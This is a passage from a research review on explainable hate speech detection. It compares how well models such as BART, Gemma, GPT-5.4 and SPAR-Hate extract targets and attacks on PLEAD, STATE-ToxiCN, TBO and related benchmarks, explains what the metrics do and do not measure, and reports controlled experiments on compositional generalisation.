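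Some outputs contained words that weren't in the post. In a sentence about children raised by "sexually active couples", the system wrote "women" as the target. In the post about foxes, it sometimes wrote "apes". Calabrese and colleagues attribute these errors to stereotypes that are prominent in the dataset. BART can make them because it generates its output word by word instead of selecting from the post. The researchers suggest restricting it to words that the post contains. This would prevent "apes", but BART could still choose a wrong target that appears in the post.

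The system also misclassified counter speech. People often reject a hateful message by criticising whoever said it, and the system tended to label that criticism as a derogatory opinion instead of as negative stance. The tree has no place for the speaker of a quoted opinion, so the researchers propose adding one. They also suggest nesting each opinion under its target, which would require the system to specify who is being attacked.

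The review lists the recurring mistakes but doesn't count them, so we can't tell whether fixing the invented words, for example, would raise the score by one point or by ten.

### Why 52.96% does not mean wrong half the time

The 52.96% figure became well known partly through a study of professional moderators. Calabrese and colleagues (2024) wanted to measure how useful correct explanations are, so they showed moderators gold annotations instead of the system's output. They cited the 52.96% figure to justify this choice, arguing that a model that gives wrong explanations "half the time" would bias the results.

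Production F1 was a sensible choice, but it does not measure the share of explanations that are correct. A model that explains half of all posts perfectly and gets everything wrong on the rest has an average F1 of 50%. So does a model that gets half of the pieces right on every post, even though it never gives a fully correct explanation.

The 2022 system is much closer to the second. Its exact match is 13.88%, so about 86% of its explanations differ from the gold annotation in at least one piece. If we treat the overall F1 as an average over posts, we can also estimate how good those imperfect explanations are:

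$$\frac{52.96 - 13.88}{100 - 13.88} \approx 45\%$$

So a typical explanation from this system was partly right. Moderators may find this harder to handle than a mix of perfect and absurd explanations, because absurd ones are easy to spot.

Saying that the system was wrong 86% of the time would be just as misleading, because exact match also counts trivial differences and valid alternatives as errors. Even people matched one another exactly on only 21.59% of non-hateful posts.

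The structure of the data may make exact match stricter still. Calabrese, Ross and Lapata's released data stores each annotator's answer as a separate record. The *PLEAD* page by agostina3 on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, lists about 1,120 test rows, or roughly three per post. If a researcher scores each row separately, and three people annotated a post in three different ways, even an explanation that any moderator would accept would get at most 33% on that post.

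The share of acceptable explanations was therefore probably above 13.88%, but nobody knows by how much. Measuring it would require an expert to approve or reject each of the system's explanations, as an expert did for PLEAD's human annotations. The share could be about half, but the production F1 of 52.96% is not evidence that it was.

### Larger models on the same test

Calabrese and colleagues (2025) repeated the test with two much larger language models, Google's Gemma-2-9B and Meta's LLaMA-3.1-8B. They trained both on PLEAD to find and fill slots, and again used a fixed rule to choose the intent.

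| Model | Production F1 | Exact match | F1 on intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART system (2022) | 52.96% | 13.88% | 57.17% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B (2025) | 68.92% | 21.93% | above 75% |
| Gemma-2-9B (2025) | 69.93% | 25.67% | above 75% |

Gemma's exact-match score is nearly double the 2022 system's. By the same rough calculation as before, its imperfect explanations average about 60%, up from 45%, so the gain isn't limited to posts that the older system had almost right. The two new models score similarly despite coming from different companies, which suggests that size and broader pretraining account for most of the improvement.

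Training on PLEAD still seems to have been necessary. The same team tested instruction-following versions of these models without training them on annotated posts. On the team's own synthetic test posts, these versions filled slots extremely poorly and often didn't produce the required format.

Some of the remaining errors are probably errors in the gold annotation. In a narrower experiment, the team trained Gemma to mark only threats. It scored 73.82% on PLEAD's test posts after training on PLEAD, and 73.02% after training on synthetic posts. The version trained on synthetic posts lost points mainly by marking more than the gold annotation did, but the researchers found that many of these extra marks were real threats. PLEAD also records only one opinion per post, so a model that correctly finds both a threat and a dehumanising comparison can lose precision.

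The human score of 61.52% covers only non-hateful posts, so comparing it with a model's overall score can be misleading. In the 2022 results, the BART system's overall score is about 9 points below the human score, but its score on non-hateful posts is 25 points below (36.21% against 61.52%).

Nearly all of that gap comes from choosing the slots, where the system scored 28.61% and people 81.23%. Once the system had found a slot, it chose the words at least as well as people did. Better slot detection would therefore have helped the 2022 system more than better highlighting, which the overall score does not show. Without a similar breakdown for Gemma, it is unclear whether the same is true of that model.

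No higher score on PLEAD's test posts seems to have appeared since, and later researchers have used the dataset for other purposes. *Hate Explained* (Carvallo, Mendoza and colleagues, 2025) used PLEAD's intents to insert tags into posts from three other datasets, then trained HateBERT, a hate speech classifier, on the tagged text. HateBERT's F1 improved in eight of nine tests, by 0.2 to almost 20 points. This suggests that PLEAD's categories carry over to other data to some extent, but the tests scored only the label.

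Gemma 2 and LLaMA 3.1 both date from 2024, so the 69.93% result is weak evidence of how well the strongest models of late 2026 could perform after the same training. Anyone who tests newer models will also have to consider that their training data may include the answers, because PLEAD has been public for years.

### The accuracy cost of explaining

A model that has to derive its label from an explanation might label posts less accurately than one that can use any pattern in the data. Calabrese and colleagues found some evidence of this in 2022, when they trained five copies of RoBERTa, a language model similar to BERT, to decide only whether a post was hateful. These copies scored between 79.04% and 80.74%, about 5 points above the system that explained its decisions. However, the two systems used different underlying models, so explaining may not be the whole reason for the gap.

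It is also unclear whether the lost accuracy was worth having. Two of the five RoBERTa copies both scored 80.74%, but on a separate test one correctly handled 63% of positive statements that mention a protected group, and the other only 23%. The second copy had apparently learned to treat the mention of a group as a sign of hate.

Calabrese and colleagues argue that slots steer a model away from such shortcuts, but their results offer limited support. On AAA, a test that alters posts to detect models that rely on surface patterns, the slot-filling system scored 45.83%, while the RoBERTa copies averaged 49%. They object that AAA can be unfair to their system. For example, adding "#kill" to a post that already has a target and a protected characteristic may turn it into a threat, but AAA still counts the old label as correct. This objection is fair for some of the test cases, but it doesn't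 show that the system avoids shortcuts.

The 2025 experiment better isolated the effect of explanations on accuracy because it trained the same models with and without them. Explaining lowered the intent score by 2.1 points, or seven to eight posts on a test of about 350, which could easily be chance. When the team replaced 75% of the training posts with synthetic ones, the label-only models' scores fell by 12% and the explaining models' scores by less than 2%, leaving the explaining models more accurate.

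Producing explanations takes more computing time. According to Calabrese and colleagues, one pass through the training data took Gemma about 53 minutes with explanations and 12 without.

*To Jev or Not?* (Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos, 2026) tested models on 4,120 texts from the dataset that PLEAD's posts were taken from. In one condition, a model decided directly whether a text was hateful. In the other, it answered separate questions, and a fixed rule combined the answers. The rule counted a text as hateful if the abuse was deliberate and the text either supported a hateful entity or directed hostile conduct at a group that the definition covers. This rule resembles PLEAD's, but the models didn't mark any words, so the experiment covers only part of what a structured explanation requires.

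The strongest model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, scored almost the same in both conditions, with a macro-F1 of 0.897 for direct answers and 0.895 for combined ones. Macro-F1 gives hateful and non-hateful texts equal weight. Jev, a commercial model built to choose between supplied answers, improved from 0.826 to 0.843 with combined answers. Laya, a smaller model of the same type, fell from 0.655 to 0.534.

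The share of hateful texts that Laya caught dropped from 55% to 28% under a rule that required every element, mostly because Laya labeled the abuse as not deliberate. Under such a rule, one wrong "no" is enough for a hateful text to be missed, just as one missed slot is in PLEAD.

Over three datasets and ten models, combining separate answers significantly improved the decision in 6 of 30 comparisons, worsened it in 11 and made no clear difference in 13. Even GPT-6 Sol lost 5.7 points on HateXplain. The models in the 2026 test worked from a written definition and had not been trained on the policy. The small loss in the 2025 experiment may therefore depend on training a model on the policy it applies.

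Paschalides and colleagues also asked Jev and the other models of its type to name the kind of hateful conduct, such as a threat or dehumanisation, which is close to naming the intent. The best macro-F1 was 0.538. On a different set of texts, all of these models scored above 0.92 at identifying the group mentioned. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because some kinds of conduct are rare in the data and macro-F1 counts them as much as common ones. But the gap fits the pattern among PLEAD's annotators, who agreed more on targets than on attacks.

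## Benchmark tests of large language models that extract targets and attacks

The best models on PLEAD were trained on thousands of annotated posts. A platform would find it easier to give a general-purpose language model some instructions and a couple of examples. Researchers have tested this approach, though mostly on a simpler task than PLEAD's. In that task, the model has to identify who is under attack and which words attack them, and decide whether the post is hateful, but it doesn't have to choose a policy rule.

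### Two benchmarks with simpler labels than a policy

Bai and colleagues built STATE-ToxiCN from 8,029 posts on the Chinese sites Zhihu and Tieba. It has 9,533 sets of four fields: the target, the argument (the words aimed at the target), a label of hateful or not hateful, and the attacked group. The group is a category such as gender, race or region, rather than words a model marks in the post. At least two people annotated each post. Their agreement, measured with a version of kappa for several annotators, was 0.65 for targets and 0.61 for arguments. The researchers dropped posts without a clear target and argument, so the test leaves out some of the vaguest hostile posts.

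*Target-Based Offensive Language Identification* (Zampieri, Morgan and colleagues, 2023) introduced TBO, a set of 4,673 English tweets. Annotators marked each offensive expression and its target, and decided whether the expression harms the target. Swearing in praise of a TV series, for example, counts as harmless. A tweet with the same two insults for both Peter and John has four gold answers, one for each pair of insult and target, and a model has to produce all four.

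Neither set of labels amounts to a policy. "Artists are parasites" would presumably count as harmful in TBO, because TBO ignores protected characteristics. STATE-ToxiCN reserves "hateful" for attacks on groups, but it has no slot for negative stance. A model could therefore score 100% on either benchmark without being able to identify which rule a post breaks.

### Prompted models score well below trained ones

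Lyu and colleagues tested prompted models on STATE-ToxiCN in August 2026. They prompted each model directly and also ran it inside SPAR-Hate, a system that collects several readings of a post from the same model and chooses between them. Bai and colleagues had tested older models on the same 1,605 posts in 2025, including some models they fine-tuned (trained further on annotated posts). The scores in this table are for complete four-part answers.

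| Model | Date of test | Hard F1 | Soft F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-8B, fine-tuned | 2025 | 24.27% | 46.08% |
| ShieldGemma-9B, fine-tuned | 2025 | 23.49% | 47.14% |
| GPT-4o, two examples | 2025 | 9.00% | 23.34% |
| DeepSeek-v3, two examples | 2025 | 11.48% | 27.38% |
| GPT-5.4, with examples | August 2026 | 8.15% | 27.50% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Pro, with examples | August 2026 | 9.70% | 27.99% |
| GPT-5.4 in SPAR-Hate | August 2026 | 11.63% | 29.11% |
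| DeepSeek-v4-Pro in SPAR-Hate | August 2026 | 10.82% | 27.65% |

(Lyu and colleagues also quote 7.10% and 25.22% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet from the 2025 study. Those figures cover only the 502 test posts that contain hateful slang. On the full test it scored 6.29% and 22.45%.)

On hard matching, the small fine-tuned models scored two to three times as high as any prompted model. The newer prompted models barely improved on the older ones, even though language models became far more capable between the two tests, so a lack of general ability probably doesn't explain the gap. More likely, prompted models don't follow the annotators' habits, such as how much of a sentence to include in an argument, because two examples are too few to convey them.

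The results on posts with slang support the same conclusion. Prompted models mostly scored higher on these posts than on the full test, while fine-tuned models mostly scored lower. For example, DeepSeek-v3's soft score rose from 27.38% to 30.11%, while LLaMA3-8B's fell from 46.08% to 42.46%. Bai and colleagues attribute this to the prompted models' broader knowledge, although that knowledge has gaps too. Neither DeepSeek-v3 nor ShieldGemma-9B could explain a character that literally means "silence" but is used as a coded insult to Black people.

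Competition among fine-tuned systems seems to have raised scores very little. *Overview of CCL25-Eval Task 10* (Lu, Bai and colleagues, 2025) describes a shared task on STATE-ToxiCN in which 100 teams submitted valid results. The winning team fine-tuned GLM4-9B-Chat and scored 25.41% hard and 47.40% soft in the final round. The 13 finalists' averages of the two scores ranged from 32.58% to 36.41%, while the plain fine-tuned LLaMA3-8B in the table averages about 35%. The comparison is rough because the task used different test posts and gave teams only half the data for training.

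(One team reached 26.92% and 51.33% in the preliminary round. Lu and colleagues found that some teams had trained on ToxiCN, the dataset from which STATE-ToxiCN takes its posts, so those models may have seen test posts. They banned it for the final.)

The runners-up fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, added similar training posts to each prompt, and combined several rounds of output by voting. Their *System Report for CCL25-Eval Task 10* gives scores of 26.66% and 48.35%, slightly above their 25.58% and 47.14% on the final leaderboard.

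Another team, BMI, measured the effect of putting the annotation rules in the prompt. According to its *System Report for CCL25-Eval Task 10*, Qwen2.5-7B had a hard score of 19.26% after fine-tuning with a basic prompt and examples. Adding guidance on non-hateful content, descriptions of the groups and criteria for hatefulness raised this to 23.83%, so written rules helped even a model fine-tuned on thousands of annotated posts. Merging the parameters of the different fine-tuned versions raised the score further, to 25.04%.

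### Where GPT-5.4 loses accuracy

Lyu and colleagues also ran a three-part version of the Chinese task, which left out the attacked group. The scores for GPT-5.4 when it was given examples show which parts are hard to extract accurately.

| What has to match | Hard F1 | Soft F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Target | 54.17% | 65.83% |
| Argument | 18.87% | 62.10% |
| Target and argument together | 13.82% | 43.90% |
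| Target, argument and hateful label | 10.60% | 31.47% |

GPT-5.4 scores nearly three times as high on targets as on arguments under hard matching, but almost the same on both under soft matching. For arguments, it therefore tends to find roughly the right part of the post but start or end the span in the wrong place. Bai and colleagues found the same pattern in 2025.

Differences in span boundaries explain only part of the shortfall. Even with soft matching, the score falls to 43.90% when the target and argument must belong together, and to 31.47% when the label must also be right. Adding the label doesn't change the number of model answers or gold answers, so the second fall suggests that a little over a quarter of the accepted pairs had the wrong label. The rest of the shortfall comes from missed pairs, invented pairs, wrong targets, and spans that differ too much even for soft matching.

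These scores, like production F1, are not probabilities. Suppose a test has 100 gold targets. A model that names 50 targets, all correct, has an F1 of 67%. So does a model that names 200 targets and finds all 100 gold ones, though only half of its targets are correct. For the same reason, multiplying the target score by the argument score doesn't give the score for pairs. The product of the hard scores here is about 10%, but GPT-5.4 scored 13.82% on pairs.

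A boundary error can be trivial. In one TBO tweet, the gold argument is a two-word description of people's behaviour. Qwen3-14B inside SPAR-Hate had the right target and label but got no credit, because it marked those two words plus "that y'all be doing". Soft matching might not have helped. The Chinese shared task divides twice the number of matching characters by the combined length of the two spans, which gives 0.47 for this pair, just under the threshold of 0.5.

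An explanation can give the wrong reason for a correct "hateful" label. Another post says that the people who accuse residents of Henan province of stealing manhole covers are in fact from Beijing. The gold target is people from Beijing, but in one of its intermediate readings, SPAR-Hate identified people from Henan as the target and "steal manhole covers" as the argument. A moderator who trusted that reading would misunderstand who was attacking whom.

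Some errors are hard to classify. A third post says that Northeast China has one of the world's lowest birth rates, and the gold annotation labels it hateful. Two of the comparison systems in Lyu and colleagues' study classified it as harmless. Many readers would also consider it harmless, and a model given only two examples is unlikely to infer how broadly the annotators applied the label.

A small review suggests that hard matching rejects many answers that a person would accept. Lyu and colleagues showed two reviewers 60 pieces of Chinese posts with SPAR-Hate's answers, but not the gold annotations. One reviewer accepted 71.7% of the answers, and the two reviewers agreed on 81.7% of them. SPAR-Hate's hard scores on the three-part Chinese task are all below 14%. The review is too small, and its sample too different from the full test, to give a corrected score.

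*From Triage to Impact* (2026), a Persian benchmark, tested eight models, including Grok 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on marking the words that identify the target and the attacker's tactic. Here too, the models' spans matched the gold spans more closely in meaning than in wording.

### Why the English scores are so low

Lyu and colleagues' English results on 800 TBO tweets, also from August 2026, look much worse. TBO's target and argument scores give credit word by word, while the scores for pairs and complete answers require identical spans.

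| Model | Target | Argument | Pair | Complete answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, two examples | 38.94% | 44.02% | 4.00% | 2.61% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Pro, two examples | 36.26% | 42.40% | 3.09% | 1.73% |
| Qwen3-14B, no examples | 32.41% | 46.48% | 14.91% | 11.06% |
| GPT-5.4 in SPAR-Hate | 42.15% | 47.00% | 18.84% | 15.81% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Pro in SPAR-Hate | 51.31% | 50.36% | 19.81% | 13.33% |
| Qwen3-14B in SPAR-Hate | 43.45% | 47.96% | 20.96% | 18.68% |

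GPT-5.4's score of 2.61% does not mean that it can explain only that share of offensive tweets. Qwen3-14B, a small open model, scored four times as high without any examples, which would be strange if the test measured understanding.

The prompt probably explains much of this. The version given to GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-v4-Pro called for the "core evidence span" without specifying its length, and one of its two examples marks a ten-word description of some dogs as the argument. TBO's annotators marked only the offensive words, and the argument is a single word in all five of Zampieri and colleagues' sample annotations. A model that followed the dog example would find the right insult but still fail on exact matching. The prompts inside SPAR-Hate call for the "shortest decisive span" and require separate attacks to be listed separately, which is much closer to how TBO's annotators worked.

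Even so, every system in the table has an F1 score below 20% for complete answers. The best model that Zampieri and colleagues trained on TBO in 2023 scored 23.3%, though on different tweets.

### How SPAR-Hate combines several readings

SPAR-Hate first splits a post into pieces, each about one target. Lyu and colleagues added this step because long posts with several targets lead models to attach an attack to the wrong target.

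The same language model then reads each piece three times, with a different role in each prompt. As the "Victim", it looks for felt harm and exclusion; as the "Moderator", for clear violations of platform rules; and as the "Cultural Bystander", for slang and coded meanings. In each role, the model gives one or more answers, each with a target, an argument and a label. The argument must be quoted exactly from the piece. For Chinese posts, the Bystander prompt also includes matching entries from a slang dictionary, which are found for about one piece in ten.

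The third step is arbitration. A program gives each proposed answer a quality score $q$ based on features such as whether the argument appears in the text and whether the target is explicit. It discards answers below 0.60 and groups similar ones into clusters. A cluster $C$ then scores:

$$\text{Score}(C) = \sum_{c \in C} q(c) + 0.12 \times (\text{number of roles}) + 0.08 \times (\text{1 if the slang dictionary supports it, else 0})$$

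If two roles agree and their answers have quality scores of 0.8 and 0.7, the cluster scores 1.74. A lone answer with a quality of 0.95 scores 1.07, which is above the minimum of 1.05, but the system also requires at least two roles to agree. When the roles disagree, the language model can act as an "Auditor" and weigh the evidence again. Between 56% and 62% of pieces counted as conflicts. The Henan reading came from the Moderator, and the Auditor agreed with the other two roles.

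Finally, the program combines the answers for all the pieces. With Qwen3-14B on two consumer graphics cards, the whole process took about 23 seconds per Chinese post and 37 seconds per tweet.

### What the extra steps contribute

Lyu and colleagues ran two controls to test whether the full procedure matters. In the first, the model received the same pieces, but with all three role descriptions in one prompt, and answered once, with no arbitration. GPT-5.4 scored 8.18% on complete English answers, compared with 15.81% in the full system. The second control kept the arbitration but replaced the three role prompts with one neutral prompt used three times, and GPT-5.4 scored 7.35%.

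The roles helped less in Chinese. Compared with three neutral readings, they raised GPT-5.4's hard score for pairs from 13.71% to 17.42%, but for complete three-part answers only from 13.03% to 13.32%. DeepSeek-v4-Pro's soft scores were higher without the roles. (Its Chinese figures in this control need some caution. Its hard score for targets is 61.22% and its soft score 58.76%, which shouldn't be possible when every exact match also counts as a soft match.)

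Part of the gain in these comparisons may come from the rules about short spans and separate attacks, which the role prompts also contain, rather than from taking a victim's or moderator's point of view. When Lyu and colleagues removed any single component from the Qwen3-14B version, the English average fell by less than a point, although the full system had gained almost 8 points over direct prompting. Much of the gain must therefore come from something the remaining parts have in common, and the shared prompt rules are an obvious candidate.

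In Chinese, arbitration seems to help mainly with boundaries. Removing it lowered Qwen3-14B's hard score for pairs from 12.36% to 10.67% but raised the soft score from 34.14% to 36.58%. SPAR-Hate's gains also don't extend fully to the four-part Chinese task, where it raised Qwen3-14B's soft score from 19.42% to 22.37% but slightly lowered its hard score from 6.87% to 6.18%.

Models rarely get a whole post right. With DeepSeek-v4-Pro, SPAR-Hate matched every gold answer, with nothing extra, on 20 of the 800 tweets and 141 of the 1,605 Chinese posts. Some models prompted directly with examples did better on the Chinese posts. Posts that attack people for both race and gender were especially difficult. The soft score on these posts dropped from 21.85% to 5.30% when the model also had to name the groups.

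### A smaller model trained on the pipeline's output

Running several prompts for every piece of a post is slow, so Lyu and colleagues trained a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, to imitate the process. The training examples contained the proposed answers, the conflicts between roles and the final decision. They kept only examples that passed checks on format, evidence and the Auditor's confidence, and they never showed Qwen3-4B the gold annotations.

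The student roughly matched the 14-billion-parameter pipeline it learned from. On the English task, the student averaged 37.33% and the pipeline 37.51%. On the three-part Chinese task, the student averaged 33.67% and the pipeline 32.82%. On the four-part task, the student had a hard score of 7.04% and a soft score of 25.05%, slightly better than the pipeline. Filtering may explain why the student scored higher on the last two tasks, since it learned only from the more reliable answers.

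But the student model would probably have learned more from gold annotations. In 2025, Bai and colleagues fine-tuned mT5-base, a much older and smaller model, on STATE-ToxiCN's training posts, and it scored 16.60% and 38.61% on the same four-part test. SPAR-Hate and its student are therefore most useful where no annotated posts exist. Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't fully compare their method with fine-tuned systems.

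### Correct labels with wrong records

GPT-5.5 seems to be the newest model with a published score on this kind of task. The score comes from *VARM-Bench* (Yuan, Wen and colleagues, August 2026), a Chinese benchmark with 8,000 comments, 1,600 of them for testing. Paschalides and colleagues tested GPT-6 Sol in October 2026, but it didn't mark any words.

A model writes a short explanation that contains six marked decisions: the target, whether the target is an individual or a group, whether the post mentions it openly, the writer's stance, whether the post is harmful, and a category such as gender or region. A program extracts these decisions and compares them with the gold record. The target only has to overlap enough with the gold target, but the other five must match exactly.

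| Model, August 2026 | F1 on harmful or not | Complete records |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, prompted | 97.6% | 55.4% |
| Qwen3.7-Max, prompted | 96.9% | 49.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, prompted | 95.6% | 46.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, prompted | 88.4% | 31.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned | 96.7% | 59.5% |

The last column is a share of posts, so it measures how often a complete record is right. Among the posts that GPT-5.5 labelled correctly, 43.2% had an error elsewhere in the record. As on STATE-ToxiCN, a small fine-tuned model did better than the strongest prompted one.

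GPT-5.5's 55.4% on VARM-Bench isn't directly comparable to GPT-5.4's score of around 10% on the Chinese extraction task, because VARM-Bench doesn't score the words that make up the attack, which is where GPT-5.4 lost most of its hard-matching accuracy. A language model also drafted VARM-Bench's annotations before people corrected them, which may have made the gold records easier for language models to match.

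Yuan and colleagues attribute 77–81% of the lost records to decisions about the target and its two properties. People also find these decisions harder. When three reviewers re-annotated 200 comments, their agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.943 for the label but only 0.671 for whether the post mentions the target openly. The reviewers' targets overlapped with each other by 77.5% on average, and GPT-5.5's overlapped with the gold targets by 69.1%. Some of the model's targets counted as wrong are therefore probably reasonable alternatives, as Yuan and colleagues accept.

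The models' most serious weakness is harmless posts that contain hostile words, such as quotations and counter speech. Yuan and colleagues picked out test posts with strong lexical cues, for instance words for a group or a disability. Among these posts, the three large prompted models got the complete record right for 66.4% of the harmful ones and 35.3% of the harmless ones. Fine-tuned models did so for 67.5% and 45.8%.

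Yuan and colleagues also checked the sentences around the decisions in explanations of 300 posts. GPT-5.5 did the first reviews, and people rechecked the failures, the split verdicts and some of the rest. Only 22.8% of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's explanations gave reasons specific to the post, compared with 99.7% of the fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B's. However, 98.7% of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's explanations passed the check for claims that the post didn't support, compared with 91.3% of Qwen's, because less specific explanations contain fewer details that could be wrong.

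### Marking toxic words without naming a target

Li, Shou and colleagues (April 2026) took a narrower approach in *ToxiTrace*. They trained RoBERTa to highlight the toxic words in Chinese posts, but the model doesn't label the words' roles, such as target or attack.

RoBERTa first learns to label posts as toxic or not. A program then finds the characters that its decision is most sensitive to, and Gemini 2.5 Pro turns these into complete phrases. In the next round of training, a penalty pushes RoBERTa to rely on those phrases. With $T$ for the toxic characters, $N$ for the others, and $g$ for how strongly the prediction reacts to a small change in a character's internal representation, the main part of the penalty is:

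$$L_{\text{rank}} = \frac{1}{|T|\,|N|} \sum_{i \in T} \sum_{j \in N} \max(0,\; g_j - g_i + 1)$$

A pair of characters adds nothing if the toxic character's influence is at least 1 unit higher than the other's. If the toxic character has an influence of 3 and the other has 2.5, the pair adds 0.5.

The test used 2,533 toxic posts in which people had marked the toxic phrases. A predicted span counted as correct if it overlapped a marked span by more than half. ToxiTrace scored an F1 of 77.90%, level with Qwen3-8B at 77.87% and slightly below its teacher, Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 80.39%. It took about 2 minutes to run the test, compared with 15 minutes for Qwen3-8B and an hour and a half for Gemini. Removing only the penalties on sensitivity lowered ToxiTrace's score to 65.15%, about the same as the 65.08% that RoBERTa scored without the new training.

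The marked words also affect the model's decisions. When Li and colleagues hid them, the model's confidence that a post was toxic fell further than ordinary RoBERTa's. Hiding the same number of random characters raised the model's confidence slightly, from 0.887 to 0.902. This is good evidence of faithfulness, which is not surprising because the training directly rewards the model for depending on those words.

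These scores are much higher than those for complete answers on STATE-ToxiCN, partly because the span test is easier. Every post in it is toxic, rough boundaries are enough, and the model never has to connect an attack with its target. In the post about manhole covers, a model could highlight the accusation of theft without showing whether the writer was attacking people from Henan or Beijing.

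## Controlled experiments on why models mark the wrong words

Benchmark scores show how often a model's output differs from the gold annotation, but not why. Controlled experiments help find the cause by changing one thing, such as the training posts or the group a sentence mentions, and checking how the output changes.

### Equal accuracy, different cues

Calabrese and colleagues trained five copies of RoBERTa on PLEAD in 2022, changing only the random seed, a number that fixes the chance elements of training. They tested the copies on the adversarial test AAA and on HateCheck, a suite of short sentences grouped by the skill they test. The last three columns of this table cover sentences that aren't hateful under HateCheck's definition, so a low score there means many false alarms.

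| Copy | F1 on PLEAD | AAA | Neutral mentions of a group | Positive mentions of a group | Abuse of individuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79% | 52% | 59% | 49% | 72% |
| 2 | 79% | 54% | 61% | 55% | 51% |
| 3 | 80% | 57% | 53% | 76% | 57% |
| 4 | 81% | 47% | 34% | 63% | 57% |
| 5 | 81% | 36% | 21% | 23% | 52% |

The table shows a gap between copies 4 and 5 on positive mentions, and another of more than 20 points between copies 1 and 2 on abuse of individuals. Copies 1 and 2 nevertheless have the same F1 and similar AAA scores. Calabrese and colleagues conclude that each copy learned its own cues, such as group names or violent wording, and that none learned the policy.

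Copy 5's problem seems to be mainly with group names. If it flagged more of everything, it would score lower than copy 2 on any set of harmless sentences, but it did slightly better on abuse of individuals.

These tests score only labels, so they show which sentences a copy flags but not which words it would have marked as its reason. Slot labels were meant to remove the ambiguity by telling the model what role each phrase plays.

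### Known phrases in new combinations

Compositional generalisation is the ability to recognise known phrases in new combinations. Someone who understands "are parasites" can spot the dehumanising comparison in "Accountants are parasites" without having seen those words together.

A model trained on real posts may not manage this, because people use different insults for different groups. For example, they compare immigrants to parasites more often than they do women. The model can learn that "are parasites" fills the comparison slot only when one of the usual targets appears next to it, and few of its training posts would be counterexamples.

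In 2025, Calabrese and colleagues built a training set, U-PLEAD, that breaks these associations. They began with a grammar, which is a set of rules that a program can follow to generate trees. Its building blocks are phrases that annotators marked in PLEAD. The two main rules are:

$$W \to \epsilon \mid T\,W \mid E\,W \qquad\quad P \to \epsilon \mid D\,P \mid T_h\,P \mid N\,P \mid S\,P \mid N_s\,P$$

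$W$ covers whom or what the post is about, either a target ($T$) or a hate entity ($E$). $P$ covers what the post expresses: a dehumanising comparison ($D$), a threat ($T_h$), a negative opinion ($N$), support for a hate crime ($S$) or negative stance ($N_s$). Since $W$ and $P$ reappear on the right-hand side, the program can keep adding phrases until it selects $\epsilon$, which means "stop". A target, a negative opinion and a negative stance together form the tree of a counter-speech post such as "It's nonsense to say that Polish people are nasty".

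The researchers then balanced the combinations of phrases. They grouped similar phrases into clusters, so that "i want to burn" and "burn to the ground" count as the same threat, and used 40 clusters of protected targets and 20 of dehumanising comparisons. In the simplest trees, each of the 800 possible pairs occurs 16 times. Each hostile phrase is also equally common under every intent, including "not hateful", so the phrase alone does not predict the label.

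Balancing the intents required some odd posts. The program could put a threat in a post labelled as dehumanisation only by adding it as an extra, aimed at an unprotected or unspecified target. About 70% of the trees have no such extras.

The language model Vicuna-30B-Uncensored drafted text from each tree, and GPT-3.5-Turbo revised the draft until it contained all the required phrases. This failed for 5% of the trees, which the researchers discarded, leaving 364,261 posts. Many of these are deliberately implausible, because the associations come from real posts.

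### Threats that a model recognises only in familiar surroundings

Calabrese and colleagues trained two threat-only versions of Gemma-2-9B, one on PLEAD and the other on a similar number of U-PLEAD posts, then tested both on each dataset. Comparing their production F1 scores helps to show whether PLEAD teaches a model what a threat is.

| Training posts | Tested on PLEAD | Tested on U-PLEAD |
|---|---|---|
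| PLEAD | 73.82% | 56.60% |
| U-PLEAD | 73.02% | 76.05% |

The version trained on PLEAD lost 17 points on U-PLEAD, although its training posts contained all the phrases it had to mark. Most of its errors were missed threats. In a milder version of one example, it caught the threat in "Those people are awful and should be shot" but missed it in "Apparently, some think the islanders are awful and should be shot".

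This fits the researchers' view that the model hadn't learned "threat" as a concept separate from its context. But the example can't show what caused the miss, because the second sentence both names a different group and reports someone else's opinion.

PLEAD's limit of one opinion per post may also explain part of the drop. A model trained on posts with unmarked threats may have learned to leave some threats unmarked, whereas U-PLEAD marks them all. U-PLEAD's artificial style is a less likely explanation, since the model trained on it scored only 3 points lower on human-written posts.

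### TARGET's eight tests

The same team built TARGET, a benchmark of about 10,600 synthetic posts, to test the whole task. It contains phrases, or combinations of phrases, that never occur in U-PLEAD. Some targets, such as Nepalese people, are also new, and some posts involve protected characteristics that PLEAD lacks, such as pregnancy. A model would likewise have to handle an unfamiliar group if a platform added one to its policy.

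Strictly, compositional generalisation is the ability to handle new combinations of phrases the model has already seen. Calabrese and colleagues relaxed this definition to allow new phrases, partly because a phrase missing from the hate speech data may still have appeared in the model's pretraining data.

The table gives Gemma's production F1 after training on PLEAD alone and after U-PLEAD posts replaced 75% of the training set. "Familiar" means a phrase occurs in U-PLEAD. The exact match scores are for the mixed training set.

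| Test | What the posts combine | PLEAD only | 75% U-PLEAD | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | New target, familiar attack | 40.96% | 53.44% | 6.70% |
| 2 | Familiar target, new attack | 43.79% | 53.48% | 9.61% |
| 3 | Familiar target and attack, new negative stance | 40.93% | 53.55% | 3.40% |
| 4 | New target, new attack | 38.95% | 49.35% | 4.89% |
| 1b | New hate entity, familiar support | 10.65% | 33.44% | 8.81% |
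| 2b | Familiar hate entity, new support | 26.73% | 51.41% | 10.42% |
| 3b | Familiar hate entity and support, new negative stance | 8.29% | 50.02% | 2.85% |
| 4b | New hate entity, new support | 11.39% | 25.79% | 5.32% |
| All eight | | 22.95% | 44.98% | 5.91% |

Gemma's overall score nearly doubled, and LLaMA-3.1-8B's rose by almost the same amount, from 22.84% to 44.56%. But the overall score is a geometric mean, so improvements on the lowest scores count more. The average gain was about 11 points on the four tests with targets and about 26 points on the four with hate entities.

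PLEAD has only 173 posts under pro hate crime, so much of the gain on the hate-entity tests may come from training on enough examples of a rare rule. The 11 points are probably a better estimate of how much balanced training helps with ordinary attacks on groups.

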